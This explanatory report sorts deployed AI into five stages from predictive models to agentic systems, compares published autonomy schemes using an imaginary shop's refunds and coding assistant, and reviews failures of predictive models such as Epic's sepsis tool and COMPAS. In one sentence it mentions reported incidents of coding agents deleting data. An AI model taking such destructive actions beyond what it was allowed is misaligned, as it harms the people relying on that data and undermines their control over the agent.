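# From Predictive Models to Agentic Systems: Stages of AI Deployment and Their Risks

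## The five stages and the terms they need

Deployed artificial intelligence (AI) systems come in several distinct designs. A bank runs a model that scores loan applications. An office worker asks a chatbot to draft a letter. A programmer gives a bug to software that reads the code, edits it, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. The five-stage ordering sorts such designs into predictive models, generative models, single agents that use tools, pipelines of several agents, and agentic systems, whose agents interact beyond any one designer's control. The stages range from systems that return a number and stop to systems that bargain and pay on somebody's behalf, often with other systems doing the same. People who use such an ordering often mean it to track danger as well. Checking whether it does requires fixed definitions, because several of the terms are used in two or three senses.

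### Models and systems

A model is a trained function that computes an output from an input. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), a background paper for legislators, describes training as an optimisation problem. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the gap between the model's predictions and what actually happened. The weights usually stay fixed after training.

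A system is what an organisation deploys. For today's neural networks, *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines the model as the trained parameters (the weights) and their architecture, which specifies how to compute with them. The system consists of one or more models, an interface that takes inputs from outside and delivers outputs, and the configuration that connects these to any other components. Instructions that a company places before every conversation are therefore part of the system, not the model, and so is a database of company documents that the software searches before it answers.

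The capacity to act also belongs to the system. In an example from Sun and colleagues, a game-playing model computes a probability for each possible move, and other software makes the move. Similarly, a language model computes text. If it outputs "refund £40", no money leaves the account unless someone has connected the model to software that treats those words as an instruction to a payment service.

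When assessing risk, permissions and people are part of the system too. A bank might use a program to produce credit scores and have staff approve or refuse the loans. Under a 2019 framework from the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, the program and staff could count together as one AI system. Sun and colleagues think this reading may differ from common understanding, and they are probably right. But a wrong score that an employee looks at poses a different danger from one that automatically leads to a refusal, and looking only at the software would miss that difference.

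Other sources use "AI model" and "AI system" inconsistently. Sun and colleagues screened 896 academic records, reviewed over 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms and 43 of "AI model" and related terms. One OECD memorandum from 2024 described a model in five incompatible ways.

The five stages classify systems, although the first two are named after models. As a stage, "generative model" means a system that consists of little more than such a model and a place to type. The same language model can draft letters at stage two, run in a loop at stage three, fill every role in a pipeline at stage four and deal with strangers' agents at stage five, so the model itself does not belong to any one stage. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a guide for companies that adopt agents, notes that many of a company's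 agents may share one underlying model. In a compatible reading of European law, which does not define "AI agent", the European Commission says that an AI agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as an AI system, since it usually has an interface.

### The stages defined

A predictive model does the one task its developers trained it for and returns a score, label or forecast from a fixed set of possible outputs. Common examples are credit scoring, fraud detection and recommendation ranking. A generative model produces open-ended content, such as text, code or images, in response to a prompt. The California committee's paper contrasts Netflix suggesting a film with ChatGPT writing paragraphs. Unlike the films Netflix might suggest, the paragraphs a chatbot might write can't all be listed in advance.

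An agent is a model run in a loop of planning, acting through tools and observing the result. A tool is any function the agent can call to read from or change something outside the model, such as a search, a database or a payment. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, divides an agent into three parts. The model plans, and a "harness" runs the loop by turning the model's outputs into actions and the outcomes back into inputs. A "scaffold" supplies the particular tools, the memory and the access to other services. The study only calls a system an agent if it has a loop, however capable the model. Similarly, the World Economic Forum's guide classes a system as automation rather than an agent if people have scripted every step beforehand.

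Reid and colleagues use words such as "plan" and "decide" only to describe patterns of behaviour. An agent "plans" when it produces outputs that we would associate with planning if a human had produced them. This usage does not imply understanding or intent.

A multi-agent pipeline consists of several agents whose roles and hand-offs one organisation has designed in advance. An agentic system, the fifth stage, consists of persistent agents that partly choose their own interactions or interact across organisational boundaries, so that no one designs the whole. A company could own every agent and still run an agentic system if the agents choose which other agents to consult and what to ask them.

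That definition is narrow, and usage of the term varies. Inria (2026), the French computing research institute, finds that the definitions it reviews agree on two characteristics of "agentic AI": a level of autonomy in reaching a goal, and orchestrated collaboration among several agents. Many stage-four pipelines would meet that description. The World Economic Forum's guide is broader still, using "agentic systems" for more or less any deployment of agents, including a single agent. The OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* compares existing definitions of AI agents and agentic AI, which remain unsettled. Readers of other literature will need to check which sense each source uses.

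### An online shop's refunds

An imaginary online shop makes the stages easier to compare. A customer writes that a £40 kettle arrived with a cracked lid and asks for a refund. The shop could handle the claim with any of the five designs.

| Stage | What the system does with the claim | What people at the shop do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Predictive model | Scores the claim for likely fraud | Read the score, decide, reply and pay |
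| 2. Generative model | Drafts the reply to the customer | Decide, correct and send the draft, and pay |
| 3. Single agent with tools | Looks up the order, issues the refund and confirms that the payment went through | Set spending limits and take the cases the agent passes on |
| 4. Multi-agent pipeline | Divides the work: one agent takes in the claim, another checks it, another pays | Design the roles and hand-offs and take the exceptions |
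| 5. Agentic system | The shop's agents settle the claim with the customer's agent and seek the cost from the supplier's agent | Set limits for the shop's own agents only |

The right-hand column gives one plausible arrangement and is not part of the definitions. For example, the shop could instead use the fraud score to refuse claims automatically, without anyone reading it. Later designs can also include earlier ones. The refund agent may call the old fraud model as a tool, and every agent in the pipeline may use the same language model that drafted replies. The stage then describes the whole system.

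*Human Society-Inspired Approaches to Agentic AI Security* (Abuadbba, Sultan and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same stages outside shops, in a computer security workflow. At first, software only flags suspicious activity on a network. Then a model drafts a summary and suggests a query, while a person still runs the commands. Next, an agent opens the ticket, searches the logs and starts the repair. In the fullest version, one agent sorts the alerts, another gathers context, another proposes or carries out the fix, and another holds back high-impact steps until it has confirmed approval.

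### Autonomy and authority

Autonomy is how much a system decides and does between human decisions. An agent with little autonomy pauses for approval at each step, while one with a lot is given a goal and completes the task without pausing. Authority is what a system may read, change or spend, regardless of its autonomy. The World Economic Forum's guide lists permissions to read, write, execute, communicate and transact, as well as the power to speak for an organisation and, if the organisation expressly grants it, to make commitments that bind it.

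Suppose the shop has one agent that works through the archive of old claims for six hours, choosing for itself which file to open next, and that can only read. It has another that starts when an employee presses a button, issues a single refund and stops. The archive agent has plenty of autonomy and little authority. The refund agent has almost no autonomy, and it can move money. If both go wrong, the archive agent produces a bad summary, while the refund agent may send £4,000 where it should have sent £40. (Permission to read is still authority, mind. The archive holds customers' names and addresses, and an agent that can read them can put them in a summary where they do not belong.)

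Larsen (2025), in *How to build a strong foundation for AI agent evaluation and governance*, draws the same distinction with household examples. A robot vacuum cleaner has medium autonomy and low authority. A personal digital assistant, which may read sensitive data on several platforms and act in its user's name, needs much more scrutiny. Larsen adds that autonomy and authority are design choices, not inherent properties of the technology. This seems right, since the shop can cut its refund agent's limit from £500 to £50, or require approval above £20, without changing the model. Two systems at the same stage can therefore differ considerably in both autonomy and authority.

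### Coordination, unpredictability and risk

Coordination means that one agent's behaviour depends on other agents' actions or messages. The term applies even when the result is bad, so a checking agent that accepts a false statement from the intake agent is coordinating with it. Reid and colleagues count any channel through which one agent can affect another, including a shared file, so the agents need not exchange messages. For example, the refund agent might mark the kettle as returned, and a stock agent might later read the same list and cancel an order for more kettles. The stock agent's behaviour then depends on the refund agent's, though neither has any record of the other.

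Unpredictability is how poorly people can foresee a system's behaviour in use from its design and its tests. Larsen uses predictability in a narrower sense, to mean that an agent is deterministic, so the same input always gives the same output. A system can be predictable in one sense but not the other. A drafting model that words its apology differently every time but always states the correct amount is not deterministic, but the shop can foresee what matters about it. Conversely, two pricing programs that each follow a fixed rule and respond to each other's prices may drive a price to a level that neither programmer expected. Reid and colleagues similarly observe that linked agents show behaviours that no single agent's design fully predicts.

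Risk is the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity, most simply by multiplying the two. Suppose, with invented figures, that one drafted reply in 100 contains a mistake that costs the shop £2 in goodwill, and that one automatic payment in 10,000 goes to the wrong account and costs £400. The expected loss is 2p per reply and 4p per payment, so the payment error carries twice the risk despite being much rarer. Multiplication works less well when a single loss could close the business. Severity then needs separate attention, because the shop might not survive to average that loss over later payments.

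A failure mode is a specific way in which a system can go wrong, such as paying the same claim twice. The risk it carries varies by deployment. Paying twice is a nuisance at £40 and a serious matter at £40,000, so Reid and colleagues hold that one failure mode can justify very different controls in two deployments. Human oversight also matters a great deal. It is the ability of responsible people to see what a system does, understand it and intervene in time. An employee who receives a complete log of the night's refunds the next morning can see and understand them, but it is too late for her to stop them.

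### An order of designs

The five stages became prominent in roughly this order, but all five are still in use. Fraud scoring and film recommendation, for example, continued after chatbots arrived. Reid and colleagues, who consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, report that in mid-2026 companies used agents mainly for internal work that a person or a program could check, or for tightly limited customer-facing jobs. Systems designed to have several agents work together were still rare, but they included coding tools that hand parts of a task to worker agents and customer-service systems that route a query to a specialist agent. Consumers' own agents were also starting to use companies' services. The fifth stage is clearly the newest and has the fewest examples, though these findings cover only a selection of firms at one point in time.

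An organisation also does not have to move through the stages in order. The shop could go straight from a fraud score to a refund agent, or never move beyond the fraud score.

Abuadbba and colleagues also count five phases, but theirs begin with hand-written rules and put single agents and groups of agents together at the end. They also hold that the added risk can rise sharply as systems move from prediction to action and coordination. The definitions above do not settle whether risk rises with each stage, which has to be tested against what happens when people build and use such systems. For example, a fraud score that closes customers' accounts without human review may do more harm than a pipeline of four agents that only produces a draft.

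## What different stage schemes sort by

Several published orderings of AI systems look much like the five stages, and many also have five levels. The resemblance is partly superficial, because the orderings sort by different properties. Some sort by the kind of system, and others by how much of a program's flow the model controls, by what the user still has to do, or by several properties at once. As a result, a system can be at the top of one ordering and in the middle of another.

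Suppose the online shop's checkout page adds up discounts wrongly, and a programmer gives the bug to a coding assistant that works on a copy of the website's code. The assistant reads the files, edits them and runs the tests, repeating this until the tests pass. For large jobs it starts helper agents, perhaps one to search the code and another to write extra tests, and combines their results. The programmer must approve its changes before they go live. If the assistant's developer fixed the helpers' roles and hand-offs in advance, the system is a multi-agent pipeline, which is stage four. If the assistant decides which helpers to start and what to ask them, it moves towards stage five, although the helpers don't persist after the job ends.

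### Kinds of system

The AI ethics consultant Reid Blackman (2025), in *Organizations Aren't Ready for the Risks of Agentic AI*, a Harvard Business Review article, describes a five-stage "complexity curve" for companies. Two summaries of the article agree that the curve ends with agents in different companies dealing directly with one another, but they differ on the first stage. IDM's *Companies Unprepared for Surge in Autonomous AI Systems*, a trade-press report, gives it as basic predictive tools. Webuters' *Are We Sleep-walking into an Agentic AI Disaster?* (2025), a technology company's blog post, gives it as a single large language model plus one other model. The abstract of Blackman's article does not list the stages, so it doesn't show which summary is correct.

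The disagreement over what counts as Stage 1 affects how alarming the curve is. IDM quotes Blackman as saying he has yet to meet an organisation with the resources or trained staff to handle Stage 2. If Stage 1 is predictive tools, ordinary chatbots may already be more than the large companies he advises can handle. If Stage 1 is a language model connected to another model, the curve begins after ordinary chatbots, and Stage 2 is a larger system of connected parts. His name for the last stage, "multi-model multi-agentic AI", fits the second reading better because it suggests he is counting models and agents, though this is a guess based only on the label.

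*AI Agents vs. Agentic AI* (Sapkota, Roumeliotis and Karkee, 2025) sorts systems by architecture, meaning their parts and how they fit together. It treats generative AI as the precursor. An "AI agent" adds tools and step-by-step reasoning to a language model, as in AutoGPT, an early program that ran such a model in a loop. "Agentic AI" consists of several specialised agents that divide up a goal and pass work to one another. Some of the paper's examples fit awkwardly, such as content recommendation, which it lists as an application for single AI agents but which is also a common job for predictive models. A recommender could therefore belong at stage one or stage three, depending on whether it is sorted by its job or its construction.

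Abuadbba and colleagues divide about three decades of history into phases, and the property they sort by changes partway through. The first three phases differ in how software arrives at an answer. In rule-based automation, people write the rules. Classic machine learning learns from examples people have labelled, using features engineers have chosen. Deep learning uses many-layered neural networks to find useful patterns in the data. The last two phases differ in what happens to the answer. A "co-pilot" produces text for a person to act on, while an agentic system carries out the action itself.

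A credit score therefore falls in phase two or phase three depending on the technique behind it, although both versions are predictive models at stage one. Abuadbba and colleagues separate the phases because they hold that classic machine learning usually failed in localised ways that people could interpret, whereas deep learning made decisions opaque and hard to audit. That difference would matter to a bank that has to explain a refusal, but the five-stage scheme leaves it out.

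Under Sapkota and colleagues' scheme, the coding assistant counts as agentic AI because it has helper agents. It belongs in Abuadbba and colleagues' last phase with or without those helpers. It falls short of the end of Blackman's curve because all its agents work inside one company.

### Control of the program's flow

A program's flow is the order in which it runs its steps, including which ones it skips or repeats. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, by Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), sorts systems by how much of the flow the model determines. They adapted their five levels from an earlier proposal and give a line or two of sample code for each. The examples in the last column below apply these levels to the shop.

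| Level | What the model determines | What people still determine | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about the flow: the program just prints its output | The whole flow | Explains an error message |
| Router | Which prepared path the program takes | How each path works | Sends a bug report to the payments team or the design team |
| Tool call | How a function runs, including its inputs | What functions the program carries out | Searches the code for a phrase it has chosen |
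| Multi-step agent | Which functions to run, when and how, and whether to continue | What functions exist | Tries one ready-made repair after another until the tests pass |
| Fully autonomous agent | Everything: it writes new code and runs it | Nothing | Writes and runs its own program to find similar bugs |

The boundary at the third level is a little blurred. People are supposed to decide which functions the program runs, but in the sample code the model chooses both the tool and its inputs.

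These levels apply to any system with a machine-learned model, so they can rank a predictive model above a generative one, the reverse of their order in the five stages. If a fraud model's score automatically decides whether the shop accepts or refuses a refund claim, the model determines which path the program takes, so it is a router. A chatbot that drafts replies is a simple processor, which is a lower level.

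The coding assistant's loop makes it at least a multi-step agent. It also writes code and executes that code when it runs the tests, which puts it at the top level of the table. It would reach that level even without the loop, because the sample code for the top level only creates code and executes it once. A spreadsheet helper that writes a ten-line script, runs it and stops would therefore rank above an agent that spends all day booking travel with fixed tools.

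In their text, Mitchell and colleagues define full autonomy more narrowly, as writing and executing code "beyond predefined constraints". That definition seems better, because people can limit which files a program may reach, whether it may use the internet and how long it may run, even if they have never seen its code. By this definition, an assistant confined to a copy of the website, while a programmer controls the live version, would fall below the top level.

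The helper agents make no difference under either definition. Mitchell and colleagues treat multi-agent systems as combinations of systems at the various levels, not as a level of their own. They list the number of agents as a separate feature, alongside others such as how far an agent adapts or personalises its output. They focus on how much control people give up, and use this to argue that risk grows with autonomy.

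### The user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts agents by the user's role and names each of its five levels after that role. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement.

At the lowest level, the user is an operator. The programmer plans the repair, and the assistant completes lines or explains code when she asks. As a collaborator, she edits a plan the assistant drafted, does some of the tasks herself and can take over the assistant's work at any time. As a consultant, she gives advice while the assistant does the planning and the work. She can pause it and ask for changes, but she may not be able to take control or freely edit its output. As an approver, she hears from the assistant only when it is stuck, needs a password or needs approval for a consequential action. As an observer,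 she can only read the activity log and press an emergency off switch.

Feng and colleagues illustrate the levels with one research agent, keeping its model, tools and environment the same. At each level, the user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At the operator level, the user chooses the sources and the agent offers summaries. At the observer level, the agent downloads datasets, analyses them and delivers a finished report. Autonomy is therefore a design decision, as Larsen also held, and a very capable agent can have little of it.

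The coding assistant is at the approver level, since the programmer must agree before changes go live, but its helpers may not be. Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever issues the initial request, human or AI, so the assistant is the helpers' user. A helper that takes an instruction and returns a result without asking anything works at the observer level, and its observer is the assistant rather than a person. The programmer might not know that the helper ran. The shop can therefore learn little about human oversight from a level on this scale unless someone also specifies who the user is.

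Feng and colleagues expect the mix of levels to matter in groups of agents. If every agent were at the lowest level, they would all wait for someone to assign them tasks, while agents all at the highest level might communicate so little that people would struggle to steer, debug or audit the group.

They also propose measuring an agent's level with what they call an assisted evaluation. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it doesn't reach a chosen success rate, the user becomes an approver for the next round, then a consultant, and so on until it does. If the threshold were 80% and the coding assistant completed 65% of tasks alone, 70% with approvals and 85% with advice, it would get the consultant level.

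The test measures how much human involvement an agent needs to succeed, but the definition concerns how much involvement the developer designed it to have. An assistant that never consults anyone and fails half its tasks is fully autonomous by design, yet it can't earn the top level in the test. This is a problem for anyone worried about risk, because they need to identify incompetent agents that work unattended.

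### Several dimensions at once

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate each system from 0 to 5 on four dimensions instead of placing it on a single scale. One is autonomy, the capacity to act without external direction, which they rate on a scale adapted from the one engineers use for self-driving cars. Another is goal complexity, which is how far a system can break a goal into subgoals and balance them. A third is generality, the range of tasks a system can do.

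Efficacy, the remaining dimension, is a system's power to affect its surroundings. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score it by combining the size of the system's effects with the type of environment it works in. A simulated environment is a closed space that people can often reset. In a mediated environment, the system affects the world only through people who act on its output. In a physical environment, it handles tangible objects directly. A system that can only observe scores 0 in every environment. For other systems, the score starts at 1 for constrained effects in a simulated environment and rises by a point for each step up in effects or environment. Constrained effects in a physical environment and intermediate effects in a mediated one therefore both score 3. They present these scores as heuristics and accept that the weights may need to change.

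They rate four systems as follows.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Both language models are several generations old, but the comparison still works. AlphaGo has more autonomy than ChatGPT-3.5 but scores lower on every other dimension. Waymo's car leads on autonomy and efficacy but ranks below both language models on generality. The scales give no basis for treating a step in generality as equal to a step in efficacy, so adding up the scores, which would put the car first with 14 points and Claude second with 13, does not produce a meaningful ranking.

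The coding assistant would plausibly get 3 for autonomy, 4 for goal complexity and 2 for generality, since it does a set of closely related tasks. Its efficacy is harder to rate. As long as the programmer approves each change, the environment is mediated, and 3 seems about right. If she lets the assistant publish its changes directly, it can break the checkout for every customer without a person in between, so the environment is no longer mediated. But the environment isn't physical either, because the assistant touches nothing tangible.

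The gap is significant because software agents often act this way. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel come close to addressing it when they rate Claude 3.5 Sonnet as working mainly in a mediated environment but note that it can also affect the world more directly through other software.

Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, survey ways to measure "agenticness", the degree to which a system has the characteristics people commonly associate with agents. They use five dimensions: interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and temporal coherence (staying consistent in memory, context and intent).

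Many of the measures are concrete. One index of tool use gives an agent 1 point for each best use of a tool, subtracts 1 for each misuse and half a point each time the agent ignores a better tool, then divides the total by the number of opportunities. If the coding assistant has ten opportunities, chooses well in seven, ignores a better tool in two and misuses a tool in one, its score is (7 − 1 − 1) ÷ 10, or 0.5.

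These numbers are useful, but some measure an agent's quality more than its degree of agency. Lassiter and Bent give the example of an agent that processes returned goods by confirming receipt, restocking the item and refunding the customer. Consistency is measured by whether the agent takes the same actions in the same order on every attempt. A fixed script would get a perfect score even though it isn't an agent. For the coding assistant, this approach produces test results that could help a buyer choose between two assistants but don't place either at a stage.

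### Four changes to the assistant

The answers differ because each ordering depends on different facts about the assistant. The table below shows this by changing one fact at a time. Its column for kind of system follows Sapkota and colleagues, and its column for program flow follows Mitchell and colleagues' table of levels.

| Change | Kind of system | Program flow | User's role | Four dimensions |
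|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off the helper agents | From agentic AI to AI agent | None | None | Little or none |
| Allow only ready-made repairs, with no new code | None | From fully autonomous to multi-step agent | None | Efficacy may fall |
| Drop approvals and every other request to the programmer | None | None | From approver to observer | Autonomy rises, and probably efficacy |
| Move the assistant from the checkout to the staff lunch menu | None | None | None | Efficacy falls |

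The shop's owner would probably care most about the last two changes, because they affect whether a bad edit reaches paying customers. Neither one changes the kind of system. The five stages order systems by kind, so they need separate notes on autonomy and authority to be much use for judging danger.

### The dispute over "agentic"

Sapkota and colleagues reserve "agentic AI" for systems of several agents that coordinate, so a single agent doesn't qualify, no matter how long it works or how much it is allowed to spend. Others treat being agentic as a matter of degree. Mitchell and colleagues describe a sliding scale, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel draw up an "agentic profile" even for ChatGPT-3.5 without tools. Abuadbba and colleagues apply the word "agentic" to a single service-desk assistant that verifies a user's identity, restores account access and records what it did.

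These senses can rank the same systems in opposite ways. Two simple agents that pass a form along in a fixed order are agentic AI in the first sense but barely agentic in the second. A single agent that runs a company's servers unattended for a month is highly agentic in the second sense but isn't agentic AI in the first. If an insurer refused to cover losses from "agentic AI" in the first sense, the shop would lose its cover whenever the coding assistant started a helper and regain it when the assistant worked alone, though the assistant could break the checkout either way.

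People who agree that being an AI agent is a matter of degree still have to specify what varies. Mitchell and colleagues use "more agentic" and "more autonomous" interchangeably. Feng and colleagues separate the two and tie agency to an agent's capacity to carry out an intention, which depends on its tools. By their definitions, an agent that has only a calculator but runs all day without supervision has low agency and high autonomy. This is close to the distinction between authority and autonomy, which is worth keeping whatever terms people use.

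Lassiter and Bent warn that people also confuse "agents" with "agentic AI", and show that leading companies define "agent" differently. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic's definition requires the language model to direct its own process and tool use. A scripted program that sends invoices overnight might meet OpenAI's definition but would fail Anthropic's.

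Some of this uncertainty may reach users. Lassiter and Bent cite a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which participants hesitated to give an agent instructions because they couldn't tell how much it would do. A standard definition might help those users a little, but a clear preview of what the agent was about to do would probably help them more.

### The curve of marginal risk

Abuadbba and colleagues not only sort systems into phases but also plot "marginal risk", the extra risk of moving from one phase to the next. Their curve illustrates their claim that marginal risk can rise sharply.

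The claim that marginal risk rises with each phase is stronger than the claim that later systems are riskier. Suppose, with invented figures, that total risk at four successive phases is 10, 12, 16 and 24. The steps add 2, 4 and 8, so marginal risk rises. If total risk were instead 10, 18, 22 and 24, each phase would still be riskier than the last, but marginal risk would fall, because the steps would add 8, 4 and 2. A company deciding where to spend its safety budget would want to know which pattern it faced, since the last step deserves the most attention in the first case and the first step does in the second.

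The text accompanying the curve gives no measurements, scale or method for drawing it. It supports the curve with the example of the security workflow that moves from flagging problems to repairing them. The example is a sensible reason to think mistakes become more severe once the software can act on them, but it doesn't show how much risk each step adds or whether mistakes become more or less likely. Abuadbba and colleagues call their wider framework "conceptual" and leave metrics and benchmarks to future work.

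The paper cites real incidents elsewhere, including reports of coding agents that deleted data, but the curve it draws is still a hypothesis. Nobody can turn those incidents into a rate without knowing how many times people used such agents safely. A real estimate would need successive designs to do the same job, with the same definition of harm and a count of both failures and uses. It would also need to split the last phase to measure the step from a single assistant to several agents.

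## Predictive models

Researchers can count the uses and failures of predictive models more easily than those of systems at any later stage, because a predictive model does one task thousands of times and returns its answers in a fixed form. They have counted them for several well-known deployments, and some performed badly.

### From examples to a decision

To build a fraud score, the shop would collect old refund claims. For each claim, it would record features, which are facts it knows when the claim arrives, such as the price and the customer's earlier returns. It would also record a label of 1 if the claim turned out to be fraudulent or 0 if it was honest. Supervised learning fits a model to labelled examples by reducing its average error, or "loss". With squared loss, a score of 0.2 on a fraudulent claim gives a loss of (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, while a score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.01. The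 shop would then test the model on claims it had kept out of training, since a model can do well on its training examples just by fitting patterns that don't hold for other claims.

To turn scores into decisions, the shop has to choose a threshold and flag every claim that scores above it. Suppose 1% of 10,000 claims are fraudulent, and at the chosen threshold the model flags 90% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones.

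| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Honest | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flagged claims are fraudulent, or about 15%. The model catches 90% of frauds, but an employee who opens a flagged claim will usually be looking at an honest one. This is because the base rate, the share of all claims that are fraudulent, is only 1%. Honest claims are so much more common that the 5% the model wrongly flags outnumber the frauds it catches. If 10% of claims were fraudulent and the model flagged each kind at the same rates, 900 of 1,350 flags would be correct, or two in three.

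Overall accuracy is also a poor guide when base rates are low. The model above classifies about 95% of claims correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would get 99% right. The California Assembly committee's paper describes a model that Toronto used in 2022 to predict when bacteria made its beaches unsafe. The developer claimed 90% accuracy, yet beaches stayed open on 64% of the days when the water was unsafe. Both figures could be correct if unsafe days were rare, but swimmers need to know the second.

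A stricter threshold raises fewer false alarms but misses more fraud. Suppose it catches 60 frauds and flags 99 honest claims. If each check costs £5 in staff time and each fraud caught saves £40, the original threshold saves £3,600 and costs £2,925, a gain of £675. The stricter threshold saves £2,400 and costs £795, a gain of £1,605, so the shop should use it even though more fraud gets through. A hospital looking for a deadly infection would accept more false alarms to avoid missing a case, so the right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does as well as on the model.

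### Proxy targets

A model can predict its label well and still do harm if the label is a poor proxy for what people care about. For example, a shop that wants to detect fraudulent claims may know which past claims its staff refused but not which were fraudulent. A model trained on those records would predict refusals, including the unfair ones.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for a programme of extra care, such as attention from dedicated nurses. The researchers obtained the scores, inputs and later health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at an academic hospital, covering 2013 to 2015. For the programme, the hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk and asked doctors to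 consider those above the 55th.

The algorithm did not use race, but Black patients had to be sicker than White patients to get the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. The developer had trained the algorithm to predict medical costs, and it did so well. Patients with the same score went on to cost roughly the same, whatever their race. However, Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because they faced more barriers to getting care. The algorithm therefore underestimated Black patients' need for care relative to that of White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated swapping healthier White patients above the threshold for sicker Black patients below it, until the patients being swapped were equally healthy. This raised the Black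 share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained new models that differed only in the label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. A new label that combined health with cost reduced the measured bias by 84%. In 2019 a wider release of such a fix was still only planned. The fix needed no new statistical technique, but someone first had to notice that cost and need were different, which testing the model on costs would never have revealed.

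### Shifts between training and use

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. If the shop trained its fraud model on claims for kettles and then began selling phones, the old patterns might no longer hold. The software would still return scores in the usual format, so the problem could go unnoticed. *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (Lin and Zhang, 2025) lists "silent monitoring failures" beside data drift among the typical failures of conventional AI. A risk score for criminal defendants in the California committee's paper had a similar weakness. Its developers used data from just 452 people in Ohio, and several other states then adopted it.

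Epic Systems, a US software company, supplied hundreds of hospitals with a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 27,697 patients over 38,455 hospitalisations, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, substantially lower than Epic had reported. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. According to the California committee's paper, Epic's model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and raised many false alerts.

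Distribution shift was probably not the only reason the sepsis model performed worse than Epic had reported. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's own analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, a proxy he considered imprecise. The model also used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics may already suspect an infection, so an alert that relies on them can come too late to help. Results also varied a lot between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

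Epic released a second version in 2022. Hospitals train it on their own patients, and its label is a clinical definition of sepsis (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*). *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The new version performed better, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. But more than 100 organisations still used the old version in August 2025.

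False alarms remained common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. At Oregon Health & Science University, the model wrongly flagged 12% of patients without sepsis, three times the 4% at MetroHealth in Cleveland. But 26% of the patients flagged at Oregon had sepsis, compared with 20% at MetroHealth, because sepsis was more than three times as common at Oregon. The score threshold needed to catch 60% of cases also varied, from 14 to 37 across sites. A hospital that copied another hospital's threshold could miss many more patients than it expected.

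### Unequal errors

A model can make more mistakes about one group of people than another, and there are several ways to compare its error rates. Suppose the shop receives 1,000 claims from each of two groups of customers, with fraud rates of 10% and 2%. In both groups, the model catches 80% of the frauds and half of the claims it flags are fraudulent, so a flag is equally reliable for either group. But the model wrongly flags 80 of the 900 honest customers in the high-fraud group (9%) and 16 of the 980 in the low-fraud group (under 2%), so honest customers in the high-fraud group are over five times as likely to be wrongly flagged.

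*Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) describes a dispute over COMPAS, a score for the risk that an offender will commit another crime. The news organisation ProPublica showed that the score's error rates differed by race. Northpointe, its developer, replied that a given score meant the same risk for each group. Other researchers then proved that a model can't meet both standards except in special cases, such as when its predictions are perfect or the groups have the same base rate of reoffending. Both standards also assume that the recorded outcomes are accurate. If police are more likely to accuse minorities unfairly of breaking parole, a model can meet either standard and still repeat that unfairness.

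Dutch cities have faced these problems when looking for welfare fraud. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports tested a model that Rotterdam had used and found that the profiles with the highest risk scores included a non-Dutch mother in financial difficulty (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025). Being young and speaking little Dutch raised the score further.

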